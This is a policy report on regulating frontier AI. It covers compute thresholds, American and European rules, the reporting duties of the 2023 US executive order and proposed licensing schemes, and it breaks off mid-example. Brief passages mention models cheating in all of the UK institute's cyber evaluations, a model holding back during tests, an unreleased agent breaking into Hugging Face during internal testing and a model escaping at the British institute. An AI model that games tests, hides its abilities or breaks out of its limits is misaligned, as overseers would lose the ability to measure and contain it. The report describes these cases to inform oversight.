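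Proponents of such a crude filter accept that it should trigger only modest duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results would then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. Regulators already use filters like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the site in detail. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without first proving that a particular platform does harm.

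Sara Hooker made the opposing case a month before the final version of that paper. She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first objects that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. That is true as far as danger goes, since neither number marks a point at which research had found new risks. The numbers do have a rationale relative to existing models, because 10^26 lay just above every known model when the White House chose it and 10^25 covered the best models of the day.

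Her second objection is that a model's size is becoming a less reliable guide to its performance. Falcon, a model with 180 billion weights, did worse than Llama 3 with 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score from models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the most advanced language models have still consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

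Both can be right. Hooker's comparisons show that a new small model can beat an old large one, which is the ageing problem again, but they do not show small training runs producing the best models in the world. How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. Compute is a good guide for finding out early about abilities that no model has shown before, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, think are likely in more capable models. It is a poor guide for controlling a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, because smaller models will soon offer the same help. A reporting duty fits the first aim, but many supporters of licensing also have the second in mind.

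The order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological data shows how poorly a compute threshold can track risk. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, yet Hooker reports that such models don't clearly present more risk than earlier ones. Developers could also easily avoid this threshold by keeping biological data to just under half of the training set. Their models would then face only the threshold for general models, which was a thousand times higher.

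### Compute that the count leaves out

After the main training run, developers train the model further, give it tools and let it reason at length before it answers. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while adding little to the total compute used. Heim and Koessler accept the estimate but would count only the main run's compute, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% and a regulator could not keep re-measuring every modified version. They also expected improvements after training to rarely let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute.

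That expectation has not held up. OpenAI released o1 later the same year, and models that reason at length soon became standard. Drafters of recent rules have instead counted more of the computing used to develop a model. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act suggests adding fine-tuning and synthetic data generation to the total, and the American bills discussed below go further. None of these totals includes the computing that customers use when they run the model, which can determine whether an agent completes a task, as the UK institute found with its token budgets.

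Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to write training examples for a small one, the student. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student 5 × 10^24. The student gains much of the teacher's skill but falls below both the American and European thresholds. Counting the compute used to write the examples, as the EU text suggests, would raise the student's total slightly. Counting the teacher's whole training run would put the student above every threshold, but it would do the same to every other small model trained on a large model's output, including harmless ones.

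Developers can also combine models. A product may pass a request through three models in sequence, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, so that each falls below the 10^26 threshold but their total exceeds it. Hooker found no guidance on whether to add them up. Another design, the mixture of experts, sends each request to only some parts of a larger network. Hooker recommends counting the training of all the parts, since performance depends on all of them.

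Her own proposal is to rank models by an index that combines compute with several measures of performance and risk, and to cover the top 5 to 10% of models released each year. Regulators would examine a predictable number of models, both current and future. But the index would be better than compute only if it included good tests of dangerous abilities, and developers would learn a model's ranking only after building it.

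### Lines in force and in draft

Two American bills from July 2026 combine these kinds of test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems. The fifth test below is the classified one that Trump assigned to the National Security Agency (NSA) in Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

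| Rule | Who or what it covers | Most obvious gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, in force | Models above 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows that one poses no systemic risk; the Commission can add others | Efficient or distilled models that the Commission has not added |
| California's SB 53, in force | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Capable models below 10^26 |
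| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Models above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; tiers by revenue and AI spending | Capable models below 10^26; developers that spend heavily but sell little |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Systems built with over $100 million of computing that earned at least $500 million the year before | New, unreleased and downloadable models |
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Models above a secret level of hacking skill | Biological and other dangers; models that developers do not bring in |

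The European threshold creates only a presumption, so officials can correct mistakes by exempting a model above it or adding one below it. Before adding a smaller model, the Commission considers factors such as its data, its users and whether at least 10,000 European businesses have registered to use it. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. The department would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a threshold, but only Congress could do that. The bill's printed text gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations, which is obviously a typesetting error for 10^26, the figure in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One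 AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Money as a test

The kill-switch bill's cost test works as a compute threshold that rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 rates, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices have kept falling at the pace they cite, it bought about twice as much by mid-2026. The rising threshold spares smaller companies but doesn't account for better algorithms. The bill uses American cloud prices, as determined by the Homeland Security secretary, so a company with its own chips couldn't avoid the rule by reporting a low internal cost. It counts the computing used to "develop" a system, and a company could dispute whether that includes failed runs and experiments.

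The FRONTIER Act uses revenue and AI spending to decide how much each developer must do. Revenue is a weak indicator of danger, but it identifies companies that can afford lawyers and testers, and companies whose models many people depend on. A developer counts as large if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion of investors' money and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, regardless of what it had built.

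The kill-switch bill depends more heavily on revenue, because it excludes any system whose own revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year. If every new model is a separate system, one launched in January 2027 could not qualify until January 2028, by which time its developer may have replaced it. Treating ChatGPT, for example, as one continuing system would avoid this delay. The bill doesn't specify which reading applies, though it requires the department to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

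A rule can miss models that have not been released. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover that incident, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill covers only systems that operators offer to others, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

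### Testing the model itself

Executive Order 14409 comes closest to testing for the danger itself. After classified benchmarking, the NSA director decides how skilled at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that met the threshold would qualify whatever its size, even if it were small and distilled. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below it. But developers also can't check their own models against the threshold, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials apply it evenly.

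Heim and Koessler's reasons for not using capability tests as a first filter apply here. Nobody can run one before the model exists. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, and the developer or the model may hold back during the test. The UK institute's experience of models cheating in all its cyber evaluations suggests that this last problem is real. The order covers only hacking, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model. Because the framework is voluntary, the NSA may not see a model before release unless its developer submits it.

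### Models that anyone can download

The compute thresholds apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones, because the way a developer releases a model doesn't change how many operations it took to train. They are weaker at catching changes made after release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Someone who downloads a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can therefore remove its safeguards with 5 × 10^23 more, and the total stays below 10^26.

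The FRONTIER Act's wording creates the opposite problem for a model that is already above the compute threshold. The compute total includes the original training run and whatever a later developer adds, so a university group that slightly modified such a model might count as having trained a frontier model itself. The group would have only the lightest duties, but few such groups would expect to have any.

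The kill-switch bill applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or an API. It doesn't seem to cover a developer that only publishes its weights, although it would cover a cloud company earning enough from the same model. The department would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updates the definitions. But a wider definition would not help much, because a developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's machines.

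Like the British institute, the NSA could test any open-weight model once its developer had published it. But by then everyone else would have the model too, so the government would lose the benefit of the early access the order offers it, up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Officials can get early access to an open-weight model only if its developer comes to them before publishing, and the Chinese companies behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have little reason to do so.

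## What the 2023 US executive order made companies report, and its revocation

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers many subjects, including privacy and radio spectrum, and four parts of it concerned the government's ability to oversee frontier AI. The order required developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department. It also directed Commerce to write rules making cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and directed federal agencies to hire AI specialists quickly.

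An executive order is an instruction from the president to government departments. It cannot give them powers over private companies beyond those Congress has granted, so each duty the 2023 order placed on companies had to rest on an existing law.

### What developers had to report

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that had at least tens of billions of weights, were trained on broad data, were useful in many contexts, and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards blocked the dangerous uses.

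In practice size decided who reported. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company above the line, or planning to cross it, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training run against sophisticated attackers
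- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done about them

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen could truthfully report that it had no results.

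Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including individuals, had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters in a single data center with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second and connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits a second. It was the first attempt to compel disclosure of the information that Whittlestone and Clark had described in 2021 as an early warning.

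### How a defense production law reached AI companies

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law (Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2023). Presidents mostly use it to speed up the delivery of supplies. One section lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, had used it to survey other industries.

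BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, and they will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore has to know which American companies can build such models, and whether it should encourage them to build more. It also needs test results and security details, because a model that behaves unpredictably, or that an enemy can tamper with, is of little use in a weapon. Adversaries may also use the models, so officials need to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare.

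The first part of that argument describes an ordinary industrial survey. The last part is a stretch, because a model's ability to help a terrorist has little to do with what American industry can supply. BIS linked the two by arguing that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers.

At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo over the order's use of the Defense Production Act, telling her that Congress had meant the act for wartime procurement. Obernolte, a California Republican, later sponsored the bill to put the US testing center into law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the reporting duty, reported in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) that Raimondo answered by listing other uses of the act, such as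 for semiconductors. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, also pointed out that the order relied on a Cold War law.

Obernolte's objection is weak because the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, energy production and space, none of which requires a war. A better objection is that the act lets the government collect information to administer the act, but Commerce was using it to permanently supervise the safety of commercial products. By Commerce's reasoning, the government could demand safety reports from almost any industry that sells to the military. The order ended before a court settled the question.

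### Why the duty was not a license

Raimondo said at Stanford's Hoover Institution in January 2024 that a planned survey would make companies tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and share the safety data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* notes that she did not say what the government might do with the information. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said in an interview that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to "meet that bar" (Carrier Management, 2024).

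The reporting section set no standard for models to meet, and it did not let Commerce refuse a training run, attach conditions to a release or withdraw a model from sale. A company could have reported that its newest model gave real help in making a biological weapon and released it the next day without breaking the reporting duty. The risk of punishment came from not reporting. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies that ignored the proposed rule risked civil and criminal penalties. In the table of instruments at the start, the reporting requirement counts as registration or notification.

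The choice of law helps explain why the order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. The Commerce Department was using a clause about obtaining information, which does not cover stopping a product. To require permission, Biden would have needed a different power or a new act of Congress.

### The first reports and the quarterly rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. By the order's first anniversary, companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The statement does not give the number of companies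 or models. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing the companies' answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The government therefore learned mostly about companies' plans that year.

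The rule that BIS proposed that month would have turned the survey into a routine:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
2. BIS would send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days.
3. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.
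4. After reporting an activity, the company would keep filing until it had reported nothing new for seven quarters in a row.

Large training runs take months to prepare, so most notifications would probably have arrived before training began, but the schedule left a gap. Suppose a company filed on April 15 and decided the next day to train a model on a cluster that had just reached the threshold. The run might take about a month, but the company would not have to report it until July 15, and BIS might not get its answers until mid-August. By then the model could be on sale. The gap would have weakened the early warning, though it mattered less than it would under a license because the rule gave officials no power to delay a release.

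BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. It dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by linking several sites. It raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second and excluded "sparsity", the trick of skipping multiplications by zero. The original order did not say whether to count it. This matters because Isambard-AI's rating, which includes sparsity, works out at about 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second per chip:

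10^20 ÷ (3.9 × 10^15) ≈ 26,000 chips

Nvidia's chips reach only half that rating without sparsity, so the proposed definition would have required about 52,000 of them.

The order named three subjects for reports, and BIS's proposal added a fourth, which covered other information about a model's safety and reliability and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS's explanation attributed this subject to the order too. The addition would have let officials ask about an accident during internal testing, which the other three subjects did not clearly cover. It also gave companies reason to fear that the questions would have no limit.

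BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, about two and a half full-time jobs. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be a minor cost for developers that spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. Keeping the reported information secret was a more serious problem. BIS called it "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A single file describing where the largest clusters are and how each developer guards its weights would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

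The rule would have covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company could include a university. The rule would not have covered a Chinese developer training models in China, so it would have given the government no information about the competitors that worried it most.

### Foreign customers of cloud providers

To regulate cloud providers, Biden used emergency economic powers, relying on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The training reports in Commerce's January 2024 know-your-customer proposal, described earlier, came from the order. A provider would also have had to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' training runs. Commerce could exempt providers from the identity checks on particular resellers or accounts that followed good security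 practices.

Until the department defined which models could help with cyberattacks, the order counted only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold. A smaller model built specifically to break into networks would not have triggered a report.

### Hiring AI specialists across the government

The order told agencies to carry out an "AI talent surge". Within 45 days, White House officials had to decide which skills the government needed most and set up a task force to speed up and track hiring. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, had 60 days to consider letting agencies skip parts of the usual competitive process for computer scientists, engineers and similar staff. It had 90 days to coordinate a shared recruitment round for several agencies, and 120 days to explain how agencies could use existing bonuses and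 special pay rates. The Defense Department had to recommend ways around obstacles to hiring noncitizens.

Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) listed the talent surge among the work under way by the end of January 2024. The surge's effect on oversight is difficult to measure. Commerce's anniversary statement gives a figure of about 280 members for an AI safety consortium but no figure for specialists hired.

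A government-wide total would not settle the matter either, because the hiring drive was part of the order's provisions on agencies' own use of AI. Many of the recruits it sought would have bought, built or managed AI systems for their agencies. A program analyst who helps an agency choose a chatbot is unlikely to be able to test whether a frontier model can break into a network. The British institute hired its researchers to do that kind of work.

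### What ended and what survived

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation.

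That second order, Executive Order 14179, told officials to review everything departments had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Until those changes were made, officials were to grant companies any available exemptions. The order also called for a new AI plan within 180 days. This became the AI Action Plan, which assigned work to the US testing center.

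The consequences differed from one part of Biden's policy to the next.

| Part of the policy | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction to collect reports on models and clusters | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Instruction to run the hiring drive | Ended the same day; older hiring powers remained |
| Proposed quarterly reporting rule | Not final when the order ended; still on Commerce's agenda in September 2025 |
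| Proposed cloud-customer rule | Not final by the end of 2025 |
| Information power in the Defense Production Act | Not affected by the revocation |
| National emergency over cyberattacks | Still in effect in March 2025 |
| October 2024 national security memorandum on AI | Left off the list of revocations, but put under review |

The quarterly rule was probably on the agenda more because of slow paperwork than because BIS intended to finish it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported it at the "final rule stage", in a list that also included the withdrawal of the chip-diffusion rule. The proposal cited Biden's revoked order as part of its legal authority, so BIS would have had to rewrite that part before issuing the rule.

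The national security memorandum had made the US testing center the government's main office for evaluating advanced models. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) calls for a review of all national security memoranda from the Biden years. It also includes a March 2025 letter in which Trump told Congress that the cyber emergency remained in effect.

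The revocation removed an instruction to the Commerce Department but left its legal power to collect information under the Defense Production Act. The 2012 order that gave the department this power was not among the 78 that Trump revoked. Commerce could have sent AI companies another survey the following week, as long as Congress kept the act in force.

### What the government could no longer see

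Without the reporting duty, the government depended on what developers chose to share. Until May 2026, the US testing center had agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. For more than 15 months after the duty ended, some of the world's largest developers had no known arrangement entitling the center to their test results, though they could share them informally.

Losing the information about clusters was less serious, since outsiders such as Epoch AI already map the largest data centers. Those maps show roughly how much computing a company has, but not what it plans to train in the next six months. Under the order, companies would have had to report those plans to officials.

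Information about the security of weights is harder to replace, because testing a model through a programming interface doesn't reveal who can copy its weights or how well the company would resist a determined spy. Biden's order made companies describe how they protected the weights. A foreign government that stole them could run the model without any of its developer's safeguards.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models and cybersecurity partly revived the 2023 hiring drive, with a narrower search. It told the Office of Personnel Management to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through a program called the U.S. Tech Force, according to the Congressional Research Service, which noted that some of the new order's tasks resembled those in Biden's. Commerce presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but they describe models and security measures that the companies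 have since replaced.

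## How a license for frontier AI would work

A license would have made companies wait for government permission, which Biden's 2023 order did not. Between May and September of that year, a company head, a group of researchers and two senators had already made three separate licensing proposals. The proposals differed on which models needed permission, and when.

### Three proposals from 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing AI at a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Lindsey Graham noted that a commission has to license nuclear power plants and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could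 revoke the license. Under his proposal, models would have to pass set tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would check the results.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), not for the models of 2023. He said getting there might take a long time. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone offered a product to 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. When Graham pressed her,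 she agreed that some tools might need a license.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, stricter than voluntary certification or fines. It supported licensing only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate, and it warned that licensing the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Jess Whittlestone, who had made the 2021 case for government measurement, and Sara Hooker, who criticized compute thresholds a year later. Contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

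Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced their framework on September 8. According to Inside Privacy (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. The text his office published covers models like GPT-4, which was already on sale.

| | Altman | Anderljung and colleagues | Blumenthal and Hawley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
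| Models covered | Those above a capability threshold, in future | General-purpose models that could severely threaten public safety | GPT-4 and similar models, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
| What needs a license | Development and release | Wide release, and possibly development | Developing such models |
| Who examines | A new agency and independent auditors | A new or existing agency and outside experts | A new independent body with power to audit |
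| Power to withdraw | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

The senators' scheme would have applied to OpenAI immediately, while Altman's would not have covered the company's existing products. The senators' scheme would also have required one body to have two different sets of skills, one for checking facial recognition systems for errors and another for finding out whether a chatbot can help make a pathogen. Although the senators called it a licensing regime, the text requires companies to "register" and does not state that the body must approve each model before release.

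Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he testified before Congress for the first time in two years and stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025).

### What a license has to contain

None of the three was a full design. A working license needs a defined scope, permission in advance, a published standard, a competent examiner, conditions, the power to withdraw it, and a right of appeal.

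The scope of a licensing law determines who has to apply. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he would rather define the scope by what models can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A law can use both, with compute as the first filter. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a licensing procedure that would cover any model planned above 10^26 operations and let the regulator add a slightly smaller one with an unusual design. The law must also define when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers update their models often, and a full review each time would overwhelm the agency, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter reassessment before large updates.

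A license requirement makes an activity illegal until the agency approves it, so the law has to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to block a new medicine, after which the company could sell it. Under the same rule, an understaffed AI agency would let models onto the market whenever it ran out of time to review them. If missing the deadline meant rejection instead, understaffing would keep models off the market. The penalty also has to outweigh the profit from operating without a license. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal set a fine of $1 million for each day a developer offers a model without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A company with $5 billion of revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it might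 pay the fine and keep selling.

An applicant needs to know what it must show. Salvador wants requirements that can be tested by experiment, are as specific as possible, and together are enough to justify a release. For example, a company and an official can both check whether filters block 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, whereas "the model must be safe" is too vague to test. The agency can publish that figure and still keep the test requests secret.

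The agency then needs enough competent staff to judge the evidence, access to the model, and the right to inspect the company's records and premises. If a team of ten spent half a year on each application, reviewing the 14 to 16 models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier would occupy 70 to 80 people full time, which is most of the British institute's technical staff. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee tend to end up serving those companies. They suggest rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they join a company they regulated. Such waiting periods make the job less attractive to the specialists the agency most needs.

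Conditions let the agency give an answer between yes and no. Anderljung's group sorts models into four classes by assessed risk:

- A model with no severe risk needs no special conditions.
- If the risk is unclear, the developer watches for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months, and restricts who can receive the weights.
- If some uses are dangerous and others valuable, the developer checks customers' identities, limits fine-tuning or bans certain uses. One example is an assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them.
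- A model with severe risks that nobody can reliably control stays unreleased, and the developer should consider deleting it.

The power to withdraw a license matters because users find abilities that testers missed. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX jets after a panel blew off one in flight. An AI agency could similarly suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers. Businesses that depend on the model would lose access, so the agency would also want milder options, such as switching off one feature. An open-weight model can't be recalled after release, so an agency might reasonably demand more evidence before licensing one.

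If the agency refuses a license, the company needs written reasons and a quick appeal decided by someone other than the examiner. Speed matters more than in most industries because a frontier model may be out of date within months, so winning an appeal after a year would achieve little. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise American lawmakers to define a laboratory's entitlement to develop a model and when that entitlement begins, because the laboratory's procedural rights depend on it. They also conclude that an agency would need a new act of Congress.

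Free speech law could give companies another ground for appeal. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein that the export license he needed restrained his freedom to publish his encryption program, but that ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms as speech but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a release license, even if the courts treat it as a restraint on speech, as long as the procedure protects the applicant.

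### When permission could be required

A government could require permission at four points, and could combine them.

| Permission required | What the applicant must show | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For the data center | Physical and cyber security, and the identity of its customers | Large training runs at insecure sites or for unknown customers | Anything about the model itself |
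| Before training | Plans, forecasts of the model's abilities, and safeguards | The creation of a model too dangerous for its developer to protect | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| Before internal use | Test results, limits on the model's access to networks, and staff controls | Harm from a model acting inside the company | Theft or accidents during training |
| Before release | Test results and safeguards against misuse | Misuse by the public | Everything that happens earlier |

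In spring 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed oversight of hardware, development and deployment (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). Microsoft's 2023 blueprint also included a license for data centers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could enforce licensing: processors would not carry out a very large training run without a digital license. The license would expire after a set time, so an authority could withdraw it by not issuing another. This would work only on chips that contained the mechanism, and whoever issued the licenses would have great power over the industry.

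Requiring permission before training is unusual, because most regulators examine finished products, but there are precedents where the work itself is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and to American laboratories that keep certain pathogens and toxins, which must register, screen staff and accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in this requirement. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches. The paper argues that sharing the assessment would add little work, because companies already plan such large runs for months.

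The weakness of requiring permission before training is that the agency has no model to test. It could inspect the developer's security and refuse permission if that security was poor, but it would find it much harder to justify a refusal based on a prediction that the model would be dangerous.

### Why a license for release alone leaves gaps

A license for release is the easiest kind to design, and most harm to the public requires a release. But a finished model can also do damage before release, when staff and hired testers use it for weeks or months. Some models may never be released, because a company can earn more by using one to write software or design drugs and selling the results. Anderljung and colleagues made these points in 2023. A release license would not have applied to the internal OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

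An internal-use license would have covered it only if the law treated testing as use. Lawmakers might well exempt testing to avoid slowing down work that the agency wants companies to do. But a hacking test gives a model tools and a task that requires using them, so it needs strong isolation. An agency could license the place where tests happen, as governments do with laboratories that handle pathogens, and let companies choose the tests. The agency's own test site should meet the same conditions, given the escape at the British institute in August.

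A license required only for release also does not protect against theft. A thief who copies a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safeguards. If the agency had refused a release because the model could help someone make a pathogen, the refusal would not bind the thief. A release license could even add to this danger, because models judged too risky to sell would sit on company servers while developers worked on fixes. A license that applied during development could require strong security before training began, and could require developers to secure or delete any model that was refused release.

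### An application from start to finish

Larkfield is an invented company with 400 staff, and the deadlines and pass marks in its story are invented too. The steps follow the procedure that Salvador adapted mainly from the FAA's approval of new aircraft types, with an appeal added. Larkfield plans to train a language model, Heron, with 3 × 10^26 operations in a rented data center. That is three times the threshold, so on February 1 it applies to the agency for permission to train. It submits five documents:

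- a description of Heron's design and training data, and of how Larkfield will sell it
- a schedule of the training run, with the number of operations in each stage
- forecasts of what Heron will be able to do at set points during training, with margins of error
- a plan for testing it at each of those points, and safeguards for the run
- evidence of security at the data center and wherever else the weights or passwords will be

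The agency has 45 days to decide. A board of officials and independent experts asks how Larkfield made its forecasts, and Larkfield sends results from smaller models with a similar design. Inspectors judge that the data center could keep out ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. The board decides that this is enough security for a model as capable as Larkfield forecasts, and it authorizes the training run on March 15.

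Training starts on April 1 and should take 90 days. Larkfield forecast that Heron would solve 20 to 30% of a set of expert hacking tasks a third of the way through the run. On May 1 it solves 48%. Larkfield has to raise its forecast for the finished model, which now needs better security than the data center has. The board stops the run for two weeks while the operator tightens access to the weights. This rule gives Larkfield a reason to forecast honestly, because a low forecast risks a pause and a high one requires it to pay for security it does not need.

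While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and Larkfield proposes an experiment for each. One is the filter standard mentioned earlier, which requires Heron to block at least 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. Another is that expert attackers fail to find a universal jailbreak within ten days.

Larkfield applies for release on July 20, and the agency has 90 days to answer. The company reports that it sent Heron 300 harmful requests and that the filters stopped all of them. The examiner rejects this as proof. Filters that let through exactly 1 request in 1,000 would still stop all 300 most of the time:

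0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

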